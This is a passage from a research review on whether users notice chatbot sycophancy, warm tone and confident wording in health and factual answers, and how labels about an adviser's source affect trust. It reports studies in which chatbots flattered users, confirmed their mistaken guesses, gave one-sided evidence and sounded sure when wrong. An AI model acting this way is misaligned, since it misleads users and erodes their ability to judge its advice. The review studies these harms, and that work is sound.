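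But the chatbot picked 8-10-12 to match the user's guess and would have done so under either rule, so the sequence is no evidence for the narrower rule. The user should have stayed at 60%. If the chatbot had picked at random from all even-number sequences, nine times out of ten it would have shown something like 2-8-14, which rules out the narrower rule.

Batista and Griffiths also prove that a population of such users gets no closer to the truth on average. Suppose 100 people each start out 60% confident in the narrower rule, and 60 of them guess that rule while 40 guess the broader one. The 60 all see a sequence that fits the narrower rule. Of the 40, four happen to see a sequence that goes up by two, and 36 see one that doesn't. The 64 people whose sequence fit the narrower rule are now about 94% confident in it, and the other 36 have ruled it out. The group's average confidence in the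 narrower rule is still 60%, and it would be the same whichever rule was true.

To test the theory, the researchers gave 557 people this task with a chatbot based on GPT-5.1. The correct rule was that all three numbers were even. Participants saw 2-4-6 and then two more sequences from the chatbot. After each sequence, they stated a rule and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be right.

Among participants who saw random even-number sequences, 29.5% found the rule. The rate was 5.9% with the default chatbot, which had no special instructions for choosing sequences, and 8.4% with a chatbot told to pick sequences that fitted the user's guess. Confidence rose by 5.4 points with the default chatbot and by 9.5 with the one that confirmed guesses, but fell by 56.8 with random sequences. Most people who saw random sequences still didn't find the rule, but they had much better reason to doubt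 their first guess.

Some comparisons supported the theory less clearly. A chatbot that chose sequences to contradict the user's guess lowered confidence by 20.6 points, but its discovery rate of 14.1% was not significantly higher than the confirming chatbot's 8.4%. More people left before giving a final confidence rating when the sequences were random, though too few to explain such a large gap. The default chatbot may have chosen confirming examples because it treated a stated guess as a request to illustrate it, rather than because training had rewarded agreement.

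Every sequence in the random, confirming and contradicting conditions obeyed the true rule, so checking them one by one would not have exposed the problem. Similarly, someone who suspects that a supplement is helping them sleep could receive a list of real, correctly summarized studies that found a benefit. The list would still mislead them if the chatbot had left out studies that found no benefit.

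*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) examines one-sided answers in political conversations. Brief conversations with a sycophantic chatbot made people's views more extreme and more certain, and people rated themselves as more intelligent and empathetic afterwards. The one-sided facts caused the changes in extremity and certainty, while validation caused people's enjoyment. Users who have learned to distrust praise may therefore still overlook the one-sided facts that change their views.

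### Users who blamed their own questions

In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) did ask people what they had noticed. Their participants were 24 undergraduates who knew the basics of machine learning. Each student had to improve two programs, one that predicted incomes and one that predicted wine quality, with a different chatbot for each. The researchers had planted four errors in each program.

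Before using a chatbot, the students wrote down what they thought was wrong, which encouraged them to bring their own theories to the conversation. A second AI system, hidden from the students, identified the misconceptions in each question and passed them to the chatbot. One chatbot had instructions to be sycophantic, while the other did not and tended to correct the misconceptions. The two performed similarly on questions without misconceptions.

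Students achieved on average 49% of the possible improvement in the program's score with the corrective chatbot, but 5% with the sycophantic one. The 5% was not distinguishable from no improvement. Students asked both chatbots similar questions and relied on them about equally often, but the sycophantic one led them to spend more time acting on bad advice. They still rated the two about equally helpful, reliable and enjoyable. With only 24 students, the study could have missed a modest difference in those ratings.

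In interviews afterwards, 12 students said they had noticed no difference between the chatbots. Another five described a difference in formatting, tone or depth of explanation. Only seven described anything related to sycophancy, such as a chatbot that reinforced their ideas or offered no alternatives. The researchers had not told the students that the chatbots differed, so these results reflect what people notice on their own, as they would at home.

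The other students still noticed some differences in the chatbots' behaviour or results. As a group, participants rated the corrective chatbot higher for suggesting alternatives and thought their programs had improved more with it. But some attributed the differences to their own prompts. One blamed a poor result with the sycophantic chatbot on having asked uninformed questions, and another thought it had offered no alternatives because they hadn't asked open-ended ones.

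Knowing that chatbots flatter people did not reliably help students recognise sycophancy in the experiment. Twelve students described real chatbots that had contradicted themselves to agree with the user but, going by the participant numbers in the paper, only four of them were among the seven who identified sycophancy during the study. Students who used chatbots often were no more likely to notice it, although it did less harm to the accuracy of their beliefs. They may have had habits that protected them even when they did not realise that this chatbot was sycophantic.

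Two individual cases show that users can recognise a chatbot's sycophancy and still follow its bad advice, or distrust a chatbot that is right. One of the seven could describe the sycophantic chatbot's behaviour afterwards, but had spent much of the session trying to repair irrelevant code it had supplied, and explained, "when I don't know, I just follow the chatbot". Another student refused to believe a correct warning from the corrective chatbot and rated that chatbot as unreliable because of the disagreement.

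### When flattery made a chatbot seem insincere

Other experiments found that flattery can put people off. In *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, Sun and Wang (2026) varied a chatbot's stance and its tone separately. They had 224 Americans discuss self-driving cars with a chatbot based on GPT-4o. The chatbot presented both sides of the issue and asked for the participant's view, then either switched to supporting that view or kept presenting both sides. It also either complimented the participant or kept a neutral tone.

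Among people who received compliments, the chatbot that shifted its position seemed less authentic than the balanced one, scoring 3.55 against 4.03 on a seven-point scale. Without compliments, the shifting chatbot seemed more authentic, scoring 4.09 against 3.71. People plausibly saw agreement in a neutral tone as an independent judgement, and agreement with praise as an attempt to please. If so, removing the praise from a sycophantic chatbot could make people trust it more, even though its arguments would be just as one-sided.

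The evidence that trust fell is less direct. Sun and Wang used a statistical model in which perceived authenticity mediated the effect on trust. They also found effects in the opposite direction. Compliments made the chatbot feel more like a social presence, which was associated with higher trust, and a chatbot that adopted the user's view provoked less irritation and resistance. Participants' attitudes towards self-driving cars did not change significantly overall.

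This study also measured noticing indirectly, by asking participants to rate how far the chatbot had changed its opinions to match theirs. The average rating was 4.58 out of 7 among those whose chatbot had instructions to do this, and 4.01 among those whose chatbot had stayed balanced. People did detect the change, but only slightly, even though the researchers had made the chatbots as different as they could and the shifting chatbot had abandoned a balanced position during the conversation.

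The clearest loss of trust appeared in an earlier experiment, *Flattering to Deceive* (Carro, 2024), which asked 100 people three factual questions, such as the month in which Napoleon died. Participants gave a first answer, consulted a chatbot and then gave a final answer. Half used standard ChatGPT and half used a version built to agree with whatever they had said. Participants had to use the chatbot for the first question, but it was optional for the other two.

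With standard ChatGPT, 47 of 50 people used the chatbot and followed its answers on all three questions, compared with 29 of 50 with the sycophantic version. Self-reported trust rose in the first group and fell in the second, though each item changed by less than one point on a five-point scale.

Carro describes the sycophantic version as highly exaggerated. Some participants blamed the instructions they were told to enter or the customised chatbot, and said they would happily return to ordinary ChatGPT. Carro also excluded 70 people, 41% of participants, because they had not followed instructions or because the sycophantic chatbot had answered accurately instead of agreeing. Excluding the second group removed some of the cases in which sycophancy would have been harder to see.

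Carro showed half of each group the correct answers during the task. Among those who never saw them, 16 people used the sycophantic chatbot and gave the same answer as it did on every question. Fifteen of the 16 said its answers were not reliable or accurate, and 12 said this was because it agreed with them. The results don't show whether these people relied on the chatbot despite distrusting it, because it endorsed each person's first answer. Someone who ignored it and kept that answer would look the same in the results as someone who followed it.

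### Why the results differ

The experiments that collected ratings differed in topic and in what they compared the agreeable chatbot with.

| Study | Topic | Agreeable chatbot compared with | Users' view of the agreeable one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Personal conflicts | A disapproving one | More trusted and better liked |
| Naveed and Fain | Policy opinions | An accuracy-first version and the default | More respectful and satisfying than the accuracy-first version, similar to the default |
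| Bo and colleagues | Faulty programs | A corrective one | Equally helpful and reliable |
| Sun and Wang | Self-driving cars | A balanced one | Less authentic with compliments, more authentic without |
| Carro | Trivia questions | Standard ChatGPT | Less trusted |

The results probably differ partly because the behaviour was more obvious in some studies than in others. Carro's chatbot agreed with every answer, and some participants recognised that its instructions caused this. In Sun and Wang's study, participants found agreement insincere only when it came with compliments. Bo and colleagues focused on agreement rather than praise, and most of their students didn't notice it. If this explanation is right, users will reject crude flattery but accept subtler agreement, which can harm their decisions just as much.

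Being able to check answers may also help users notice an over-agreeable chatbot. In Carro's experiment, trust in the sycophantic chatbot fell significantly among people who saw the correct answers, but not among those who didn't. With only about 25 people in each group, that difference could easily be due to chance. Feedback can show users that the advice failed without showing that the chatbot's agreeableness was the reason. The students debugging programs could measure how well each program performed, but some still blamed their own questions. The personal conflicts had no correct answer to reveal.

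Users may also be less willing to doubt an agreeable chatbot when they have a personal stake in the answer. Few people mind being wrong about the month of Napoleon's death, so they lose little by doubting a chatbot that agrees with them, but someone who asks a chatbot about a quarrel with a friend has a reason to want it to be right when it takes their side. The preference for feeling understood that Ibrahim and colleagues found would also matter more in that conversation than in a quiz.

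No experiment here varied all these conditions independently, so we can't tell how much each one contributes. A better test would use the same sycophantic chatbot for trivia and for questions about the user's own life, make its agreement obvious to some participants and subtle to others, and reveal the right answer to only half the participants. It would also ask everyone what they had noticed.

People asking about their own symptoms are more like the participants with personal conflicts than those answering trivia, because the question concerns them and they may not learn the right answer for weeks. That is some reason to expect them to miss a chatbot's agreeableness or welcome it. But none of these experiments used health questions, and people may be more willing to hear that they are wrong about a cough than that they treated a friend badly.

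## Warm and confident wording in medical and factual answers

Whether a chatbot agrees with a user depends on what the user believes, but every answer has a tone, which can be friendly or curt, and confident or hesitant. Readers may take that tone as a sign of how good the answer is. Most of the research tests either how a model's tone relates to its accuracy or how readers respond to the tone, but not both.

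### Training models to sound warmer

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested whether a friendlier manner makes models less accurate. They had GPT-4o rewrite the 3,667 ChatGPT replies in 1,617 real conversations donated by users, to sound warmer without changing their meaning or facts. The new versions were more empathetic, validating and informal. The researchers then trained five models on them, GPT-4o and four that anyone can download. The warmth training used supervised fine-tuning, so it did not itself reward the models for pleasing anyone. Human raters confirmed that the trained models sounded warmer.

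The researchers gave the original and warm versions of each model four tests with checkable answers.

| Test | Subject | Average rise in errors after warmth training |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA | Medical exam questions | 8.6 percentage points |
| TruthfulQA | Common falsehoods | 8.4 points |
| Disinfo | Conspiracy theories | 5.4 points |
| TriviaQA | Trivia | 4.9 points |

The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%. Warmth training raised the chance of a wrong answer by an average of 7.43 percentage points, after adjusting for differences between models and tests. The paper's abstract gives a rise of 10 to 30 points, but none of the four averages is that high, so about seven points is a better guide for a plain question.

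The Oxford Internet Institute's summary for general readers (2026) gives a medical example. Most models will describe coughing to prevent a heart attack as a hoax, but a warmer model may call coughing "an interesting response" to a heart attack and go on to call it fascinating.

### Sad users and mistaken users

People rarely send a chatbot an exam question with no personal context, so the researchers also added a sentence about the user to each question. When the user expressed sadness, the gap between the warm and original models grew from 7.43 points to 11.9. Anger, happiness and closeness to the chatbot made no significant difference. The gap shrank to 5.24 points when the user expressed admiration or deference.

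The researchers also added false beliefs to some questions, such as asking for the capital of France and suggesting London. Both versions made more mistakes after such a hint, but the warm models' error rate was 11 percentage points higher than the originals'. When the message contained both a false belief and an emotion, the gap was 12.1 points, compared with 6.8 in the same analysis for questions with neither.

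Someone with a worrying symptom may well mention both a feeling and a hunch. But the feeling is likely to be fear, and the study tested only sadness, anger and happiness.

### Other explanations for the errors

Fine-tuning can make a model less capable overall, so Ibrahim and colleagues checked whether this had happened to the warm models. They scored about as well as the originals on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest model lost 8.6 points on general knowledge. The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often as the originals, so a developer who ran only these tests would probably have missed the problem.

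The warm models wrote shorter answers, averaging 734 characters against 877, and shorter answers contained slightly more errors. Adjusting for length reduced the effect only from 7.43 points to 6.99.

The most useful control trained three models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style that was direct, concise and unemotional. Their error rates ranged from 3 points above the original models' to 13 points below, so fine-tuning on these conversations did not by itself make models inaccurate. The researchers acknowledge that the cold and warm replies may have differed in more than warmth. They also used a system prompt to tell three of the original models to be warm, without retraining them. Accuracy again tended to fall, but the drops were smaller and less consistent.

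The controls are good evidence that warmth caused most of the extra errors in these models, but the reason is less clear. The rewritten replies were meant to keep the original facts, and the researchers checked a sample of 50, so the models seem to have learned more than a warm tone. People often soften hard truths to be kind, and models trained on human writing may have learned to associate warmth with softening the truth. Earlier preference training may also have taught the models to put warmth before correctness.

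All five models date from 2024, and commercial developers may use more careful methods, so the effect could be smaller or absent in current chatbots. The study also measured only the models' errors and did not test whether people believed the warm answers.

### How readers respond to a warm tone

The extra errors in gushing answers may do little harm if the tone makes readers more cautious. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) tested this with 199 people and six difficult factual questions, such as which non-primates were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror. Each question came with a chatbot's answer, and three of the six answers were right. Half the participants had a neutral chatbot. The others saw the same answers rewritten with emojis, emotional words and an opening that called the question amazing. Everyone could question the chatbot further, search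 the web or use another AI tool, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

The warm version of the chatbot roughly doubled the odds that a participant would choose its answer when it was wrong, and nearly doubled them when it was right. Only the first effect was statistically significant. The researchers conclude that warmth specifically increases over-reliance, but because the two effects were almost the same size, it seems more likely that a warm tone makes people somewhat readier to agree in general. Even that is uncertain, because the effect across all answers narrowly missed significance. Warmth had no significant effect on how many questions people got right.

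The researchers also describe the influence as subconscious, because only seven participants mentioned warmth when explaining how they had decided whether to trust the chatbot. Four of the seven counted it against the chatbot and three in its favour. Participants did notice the tone, since they rated the warm chatbot 5.66 out of 7 for warmth and the neutral one 4.78. Their explanations don't show whether they considered warmth irrelevant to their decision or were swayed by it without realising.

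A second experiment by the same team found that warmth could make a chatbot less persuasive. Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, told 407 people in the UK about an invented city planning a flood barrier. Experts recommended setting aside a budget for its risks. Participants decided whether to approve the budget, then talked to an AI assistant that argued the experts had exaggerated. Everyone got the same arguments, but some got them with greetings, praise and emojis, some with explanations built around their own job or hobbies, some with both, and the rest with neither.

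The plain assistant lowered people's confidence in the experts the most. Adding either warmth or personal references alone weakened this effect by about seven points on a 100-point scale, but an assistant with both was about as persuasive as the plain one. The researchers suggest that people may have seen praise or tailoring as an attempt to persuade them, but they did not test this.

People's decisions followed a different pattern from their confidence. Of those who had first approved the budget, 54–60% rejected it after talking to the assistant, with no detectable difference between the four versions. Neither warmth nor personal references significantly changed trust. The researchers interpret the switching as deference to AI over experts, but nobody in the study heard the same one-sided rebuttal from a person, who might have changed as many minds.

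Participants who said they knew more about AI rated the assistant as less competent but were more likely to follow its advice. They may have judged its arguments on their merits, or overestimated their ability to do so. The budget had no correct answer, so we can't tell whether following the assistant was a mistake.

Neither experiment used health questions, and both relied on emojis and stock praise for warmth. A chatbot that responds attentively to what a worried person has written might affect readers differently.

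### Ratings of accurate and inaccurate medical answers

In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), the preprint of a study later published in *NEJM AI*, participants rated medical answers from doctors and two sets of answers from an AI system, one high-accuracy and one low-accuracy.

| Source of the answers | Average rating for trustworthiness | Average rating for completeness and satisfaction |
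|---|---|---|
| AI, high accuracy | 4.26 | 4.03 |
| AI, low accuracy | 4.06 | 3.77 |
| Doctors | 3.85 | 3.55 |

People trusted the accurate AI answers significantly more than the doctors' answers, and their ratings of the inaccurate AI answers did not differ significantly from their ratings of the doctors' answers. They did not penalise the inaccurate answers much, although this doesn't prove that people trust bad AI advice exactly as much as a doctor's.

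The 0.20-point difference in trust between accurate and inaccurate AI answers is small compared with how widely individual ratings varied. If the ratings roughly followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen trust rating for an accurate answer would be higher than one for an inaccurate answer about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if trust were unrelated to accuracy. The three sources ranked in the same order for completeness as for trust. Readers who can't check the medical content may instead be judging how complete an answer seems.

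### What a model knows and what readers think it knows

A language model often has some information about whether its answer is right. When it answers a multiple-choice question, it gives each option a probability. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) found that the largest models it tested were well calibrated on such questions, which means that about 70% of the answers they give a 70% probability are correct. Users normally see an explanation without these probabilities, and it may sound equally sure at 45% and at 95%.

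Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how much information about a model's confidence fails to reach the reader. For multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, they used the probabilities the models gave to the answers. For trivia questions without options, they asked the model whether its answer was true and recorded the probability it gave to "true". Across two experiments, 301 people then read the questions and the models' explanations, without the probabilities, and estimated how likely each answer was to be right.

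To measure calibration, the researchers grouped answers by confidence and compared each group's average confidence with the share that was correct. If people are about 90% sure of 100 answers and 60 are right, the gap is about 30 percentage points. The gaps were much larger for readers' estimates than for the models' own probabilities. On the multiple-choice questions, this was mostly because readers overestimated how often the models were right.

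That overestimate may be smaller in everyday use. The researchers chose many questions on which the models were unsure, so the models got only about half of the multiple-choice questions right. Participants used to more accurate chatbots would have started out too optimistic.

The other comparison measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The score is how often a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing would give 50%.

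| Model and type of question | Using the model's own probability | Using readers' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 75% | 59% |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 75% | 60% |
| GPT-4o mini, short answers | 78% | 59% |

Readers did only slightly better than chance, and the trust ratings suggest much the same for the medical answers. These are old models, and newer ones get more such questions right. But a more accurate model's explanations may not sound any different when it is wrong.

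### Longer explanations and "I'm not sure"

Researchers had already tried having AI systems admit doubt. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues gave people medical questions and an AI search engine's answers, some of which expressed uncertainty. According to Yazan and colleagues, first-person doubt made participants less inclined to trust the system and less likely to agree with its answers. Participants could also consult other sources, and those who searched the web agreed less blindly and became more accurate. Overall, however, people with the AI were still less accurate than people without it.

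Steyvers and colleagues then varied how sure the models sounded and how long their explanations were. They had the models begin by saying they were sure, somewhat sure or not sure. The explanations were long, short or missing altogether, leaving only a statement such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]". For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34.

The wording strongly affected readers' confidence, which fell at each step from "sure" to "not sure". Readers were also more confident in answers with longer explanations, whether the answers were right or wrong. The longer explanations didn't help them tell the two apart, since they scored 54% with long explanations and 57% with none, a difference that was not statistically significant.

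A model's expressions of doubt help readers only if they accompany the answers that are more likely to be wrong. To estimate how much this would help, the researchers reanalyzed only the ratings where the wording happened to match the model's probability, with "not sure" for low probabilities and "sure" for high ones. Readers' confidence in these ratings was better calibrated and better separated right answers from wrong ones than it had with the models' usual explanations.

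Participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate, however, because most participants lacked the knowledge to improve on the model. Across the multiple-choice experiments, they gave the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answer would have been right 39% of the time. Knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't tell someone the correct one, but it could still help in a health decision, because a patient can then ask a pharmacist or a doctor instead of picking another option.

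Wording matched to a model's probability is only as reliable as that probability. *Mind the Confidence Gap* (2025) found that larger models were better calibrated than smaller ones but still overconfident on open-ended questions. Smaller models often assigned 80–100% confidence to wrong answers. Most people ask about their health in open-ended questions. Developers also have a reason to leave out doubt, because common tests reward guessing over admitting ignorance.

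The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes the results of one test of chatbots' health answers as "confident and compliant, even when wrong". The researchers, who published in *BMJ Open*, asked February 2025 versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Meta AI, DeepSeek and Grok about cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. They designed the questions to strain the chatbots, so the results are better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it does.

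### The decline of medical disclaimers

Chatbots remind people that they are not doctors much less often than they used to. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (2025) found that the share of answers to medical questions that included a medical disclaimer fell from 26.3% in 2022 to 0.97% in 2025. For interpretations of medical images, such as mammograms, chest X-rays and photographs of skin conditions, the share fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025.

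The study recommends making disclaimers compulsory in all medical answers and adapting them to the severity of the case and the type of question. A standard disclaimer could remind people to see a doctor, but it could not help them tell good answers from bad ones because it would appear on both. Adapting the disclaimer is more promising because readers could learn something from seeing a stronger warning on one answer than on another.

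The decline could also mislead people who remember the old disclaimers into thinking that the warning is gone because the chatbot is now qualified to give the advice. Models have become more accurate since 2022, but a missing disclaimer doesn't show whether a particular answer is right.

### Which cues are worth using

Tone, like reassurance, is evidence that an answer is right only if it is more common when the chatbot is right than when it is wrong. Warmth mostly isn't, because a chatbot trained to be friendly is friendly in nearly all its answers. Ibrahim and colleagues' results might give someone a reason to prefer a less effusive chatbot for medical questions, but they don't help a reader judge whether a particular warm answer is right.

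Confident wording has a similar weakness. In an invented example, a chatbot answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly. It sounds sure in 95% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones, or 760 right answers and 160 wrong ones. A confident answer therefore has an 83% chance of being correct, barely more than the 80% chance for any answer. The other 80 answers express doubt, and only half of them are right, so a reader learns much more from this chatbot's doubt than from its confidence.

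Readers also judge answers by cues of their own, but most of these were no more reliable in the six-question experiment. Yazan and colleagues found that people who generally trusted chatbots, and people who felt familiar with the topic, did better when the chatbot was right and worse when it was wrong. Those who thought a question was too hard for a chatbot tended to reject its answer whether or not it was correct, and were slightly less accurate overall.

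Self-rated familiarity with AI terms was more helpful. Participants who rated themselves higher were better at finding the right answer when the chatbot was wrong, and not significantly worse when it was right. They didn't check more often, so they may have been better at judging what they read. In the flood experiment, by contrast, people who were more familiar with AI terms were more likely to follow the assistant, but they had no facts to check.

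Users can also check other sources instead of judging an answer by its wording. Of the 199 participants, 82 opened ordinary web pages for all six questions and 63 never did, but opening more pages did not predict more correct answers. The researchers had chosen questions on which online sources conflict, so checking would probably work better for a routine question about a medicine. People who tended to consult other AI tools were more accurate, and the researchers recommend doing so. But participants did no better on the questions where they used those tools more than they usually did, which suggests that the higher accuracy came from differences between people rather than from using the tools.

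Users can also change what they tell the chatbot. The UK AI Security Institute found that how certain users say they are measurably affects how sycophantic the answer is. This finding and the results for sad users are reasons to leave feelings and suspected causes out of a factual health question. The answer could still be wrong, because the warm models also made more mistakes on plain questions.

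## Telling people who or what stands behind health advice

Readers can learn little from an answer's tone, so it might help to tell them directly what kind of adviser they are dealing with. A clinic can state that a nurse wrote a message, and a doctor can disclose payments from a drug company. Researchers have tested such statements by changing the description of an adviser while keeping the adviser or the advice the same, so any difference in trust should come from the description.

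### A chatbot described as caring or manipulative

The most direct test of beliefs about motive is a 2023 study in *Nature Machine Intelligence* by Pat Pataranutaporn and colleagues at MIT and Arizona State University. According to *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?*, MIT News' summary of the study, 310 people talked to a mental-health chatbot for about 30 minutes to decide whether they would recommend it to a friend. Before the conversation, the researchers told one group that the chatbot cared about users' well-being, another that it had malicious intentions and would try to deceive them, and a third that it had no motives. Half of each group used a chatbot built on GPT-3, a language model older than ChatGPT, and the other half used a version of ELIZA, a rule-based program from the 1960s. The description people heard did not affect which chatbot they got or how it worked.

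Afterwards, 88% of those told the chatbot was caring believed the description, as did 79% of those given the neutral one, but only 44% of those told it was manipulative. Medical Xpress (2023) reported that people in the caring group were far more likely than the others to see the chatbot as trustworthy, and that they rated its mental-health advice higher. The descriptions made more difference with GPT-3 than with ELIZA.

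It isn't clear why the warning convinced fewer people. Liu, one of the lead researchers, suggested that telling people to be suspicious prompts them to form their own opinion, which may differ from the warning. People may also look for the good in a chatbot as they do in each other. Or participants may have doubted that a university would give them a malicious therapist. Someone who read the same warning in a newspaper would have less reason to doubt it.

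The descriptions also changed the conversations. People who believed the chatbot was caring wrote to it more positively, and it replied more positively in turn. Those who believed it was manipulative became more negative, and so did its replies. Both trends grew stronger as the conversation went on. A user who tries to judge a chatbot's motives by talking to it may therefore find what they expected.

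The experiment shows that a description can change how much people trust a chatbot, but not that it can make their trust more accurate, because the people who trusted the chatbot more had no better reason to. The researchers warned that someone could use such statements to make a chatbot seem more capable than it is. The hostile description was also cruder than most true accounts of a chatbot's incentives. Users who are told that a chatbot intends to deceive them have reason to doubt everything it says, while users who are told that raters rewarded it for agreeing with people have reason to doubt it mainly when it agrees with them.

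GPT-3 is also far less capable than current chatbots. Descriptions had a larger effect with the better of the two programs, which is a slight reason to expect them to matter at least as much today. But many people now have years of experience with chatbots, so a sentence from a researcher may change their minds less.

### A nurse, an "AI nurse" and ChatGPT

Labels on health advice usually name the source but not its motives. In an early experiment, Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024) compared people's views of digital medical advice they believed came from a doctor, an AI chatbot or a doctor working with AI. Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026), in *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, cite it as evidence that people are suspicious of AI involvement in medical advice. Their preregistered experiment tested whether the kind of AI matters, and how much the source matters compared with the advice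 itself.

In July 2025, researchers showed 1,502 American adults conversations in which a fictional patient asked for health advice. A third of the participants read that the adviser was a licensed nurse replying through an online patient portal. Another third read that it was an "AI nurse" custom-trained on medical data, and the rest read that it was ChatGPT. The researchers had used ChatGPT to write all the conversations.

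In one conversation the patient asked whether to eat eggs while trying to lower their cholesterol, and in another whether to go to the emergency room with chest discomfort. Half the participants read advice that most people would expect, such as cutting saturated fat or seeking emergency care immediately. The others read surprising advice that was accurate, according to the researchers. It endorsed full-fat dairy with fewer carbohydrates, and attributed the chest discomfort to acid reflux because the patient's circumstances made a heart attack unlikely.

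| | Credibility of the advice (1–5) | Whether the patient should follow it (1–4) |
|---|---|---|
| Human nurse | 3.53 | 3.36 |
| ChatGPT | 3.21 | 3.22 |
| AI nurse | 3.13 | 3.20 |
| Expected advice, all sources | 3.46 | 3.40 |
| Surprising advice, all sources | 3.12 | 3.12 |

Landrum and colleagues conclude that the message matters more than the source. That conclusion fits participants' judgments of whether the patient should follow the advice better than it fits their credibility ratings. On credibility, the nurse scored 0.32 and 0.40 points higher than the two AI sources, which is about as large as the difference between expected and surprising advice (0.34). On whether the patient should follow the advice, the source made a difference of only about 0.15 points, while expected advice scored 0.28 points higher than surprising advice.

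The source may matter even less in everyday use. The researchers removed anyone who could not correctly identify the adviser, so the results describe people who had noticed the label. Someone skimming a message on a patient portal might not notice it.

Participants rated the surprising advice lower than the expected advice by about the same amount whichever source it came from. When they rated whether to follow the advice, the gap was 0.41 points in the conversation about chest discomfort and 0.16 points in the one about diet. The researchers attribute the larger gap to people relying more on gut reactions when the stakes are high, but it could also reflect good judgement. An unnecessary trip to the emergency room takes a few hours and some money, while staying at home with a heart attack can be fatal, so a careful person might go even after being correctly advised that reflux is more likely.

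### Specialist labels and suspected bias

Describing the AI nurse as medically trained did not make people trust it more than ChatGPT. Each participant saw only one source, so nobody could compare the two, and ChatGPT may have benefited from being familiar. On seven-point scales, participants rated the two AI sources 4.8–4.9 for competence and the human nurse 5.6. They rated benevolence, which covered qualities such as being trustworthy and telling the whole story, at 4.8 for both AI sources and 5.4 for the human nurse. People trusted the AI sources less than the human nurse but did not distrust them, since all the ratings were above the midpoint of 4.

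People who were more sceptical of medicine did respond to the specialist label. Those who agreed more strongly, for example, that they understood their health better than most doctors do tended to rate the AI nurse as more competent. The researchers consider this their most consequential finding, and suggest that such people like medical expertise that comes from outside the medical establishment. The correlation was only 0.18, so scepticism accounted for about 3% of the variation in ratings. The analysis was also exploratory, so the finding needs to be replicated.

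The researchers expected people to see less political bias in AI advice than in a nurse's. They tested this with a third conversation, about a patient considering freezing her eggs, in which the advice was neutral or leaned conservative or liberal. Participants saw no less bias in the AI sources. The typical participant said the advice was not politically biased, whichever version they had read. Yet the conservative version, which prioritized starting a family and natural conception, scored 3.06 for credibility, compared with 3.42 for the neutral one. Many people may have rated it lower because they disagreed with it or found it unhelpful, without suspecting the adviser of having an agenda. Lower trust is therefore not good evidence that someone has noticed a motive.

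### A general loss of trust or better discrimination

A label that lowers trust can cause a general loss of trust, where people follow less of both the good and the bad advice, or better discrimination, where they reject mainly the bad advice. As a hypothetical example, suppose a chatbot answers 100 health questions, 80 of them correctly, and a user initially follows 80% of the right answers and 60% of the wrong ones.

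| | Right answers followed, of 80 | Wrong answers followed, of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the label | 64 | 12 |
| After a general loss of trust | 48 | 8 |
| After better discrimination | 64 | 4 |

If this user trusts all answers less, they follow four fewer wrong answers and 16 fewer right ones. They benefit overall only if following a wrong answer does more than four times as much harm as following a right one does good. That may be true of questions about drug doses, but probably not of questions about sunscreen. If they instead get better at telling right answers from wrong ones, they follow eight fewer wrong answers and just as many right ones.

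Landrum and colleagues found that people give AI advice less credit than the same advice from a nurse. They acknowledge that they did not test wrong advice, so their results do not show whether this protects anyone from mistakes. An experiment could show that only if it included wrong advice and counted how often people followed it.

### Health workers and four versions of a chatbot

*Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (Wadhwa, Vashistha and Jain, 2026) did include wrong advice. The study was conducted in August 2024 with 61 Accredited Social Health Activists (ASHAs) in rural Rajasthan, India. ASHAs are female community health workers who connect households with the public health system. The participants had about 15 years of experience on average, and none had used a chatbot based on a large language model.

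The researchers showed them mock-ups of WhatsApp conversations with four chatbots that gave the same information but presented it differently. When asked about the BCG vaccine against tuberculosis, all four said a baby should have it at birth, or within the first year if missed. A neutral chatbot gave only the answer. Another said that 84% of ASHAs in the worker's area give the vaccine at birth, and a third passed on the advice of "Radhika, an ASHA in your area". The last displayed the health department's emblem and began "As per Health Department guidelines".

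Each worker then judged four more answers, about half of which were wrong, and said whether she would follow the advice. Two questions were routine and had a clear official answer. The other two were contested because the official answer is hard to carry out. In one, a mother wants to give birth in a health facility but her family objects. The guidance is to keep counselling the family, and the wrong answer was to stop. The table shows how much of the advice the workers said they would follow.

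| Voice of the chatbot | Routine: correct advice | Routine: wrong advice | Contested: correct advice | Contested: wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 81.8% | 55.6% | 85.7% | 53.3% |
| What most local workers do | 86.7% | 57.1% | 71.4% | 80.0% |
| A fellow worker's story | 75.0% | 90.0% | 93.8% | 100.0% |
| Health department | 90.5% | 9.1% | 88.9% | 7.1% |

With the health department's voice, the workers followed most of the correct advice and rejected nearly all the wrong advice. Average trust would not have shown this, because on routine questions they followed 62.5% of all answers in the department's voice, close to the 65.5% for neutral answers.

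These percentages are based on few answers. On routine questions, the figures for the health department correspond to workers accepting 19 of 21 correct answers and one of 11 wrong ones. Accepting one more wrong answer would have doubled the 9.1%, and the data are compatible with a true rate as high as about 40%. The contested questions gave a similar result, which makes chance a less likely explanation. The difference from the neutral chatbot was statistically significant, but the paper reports identical regression estimates for both kinds of question. These estimates probably come from one analysis of all the answers, so they shouldn't count as two confirmations.

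### Why the official voice may have helped

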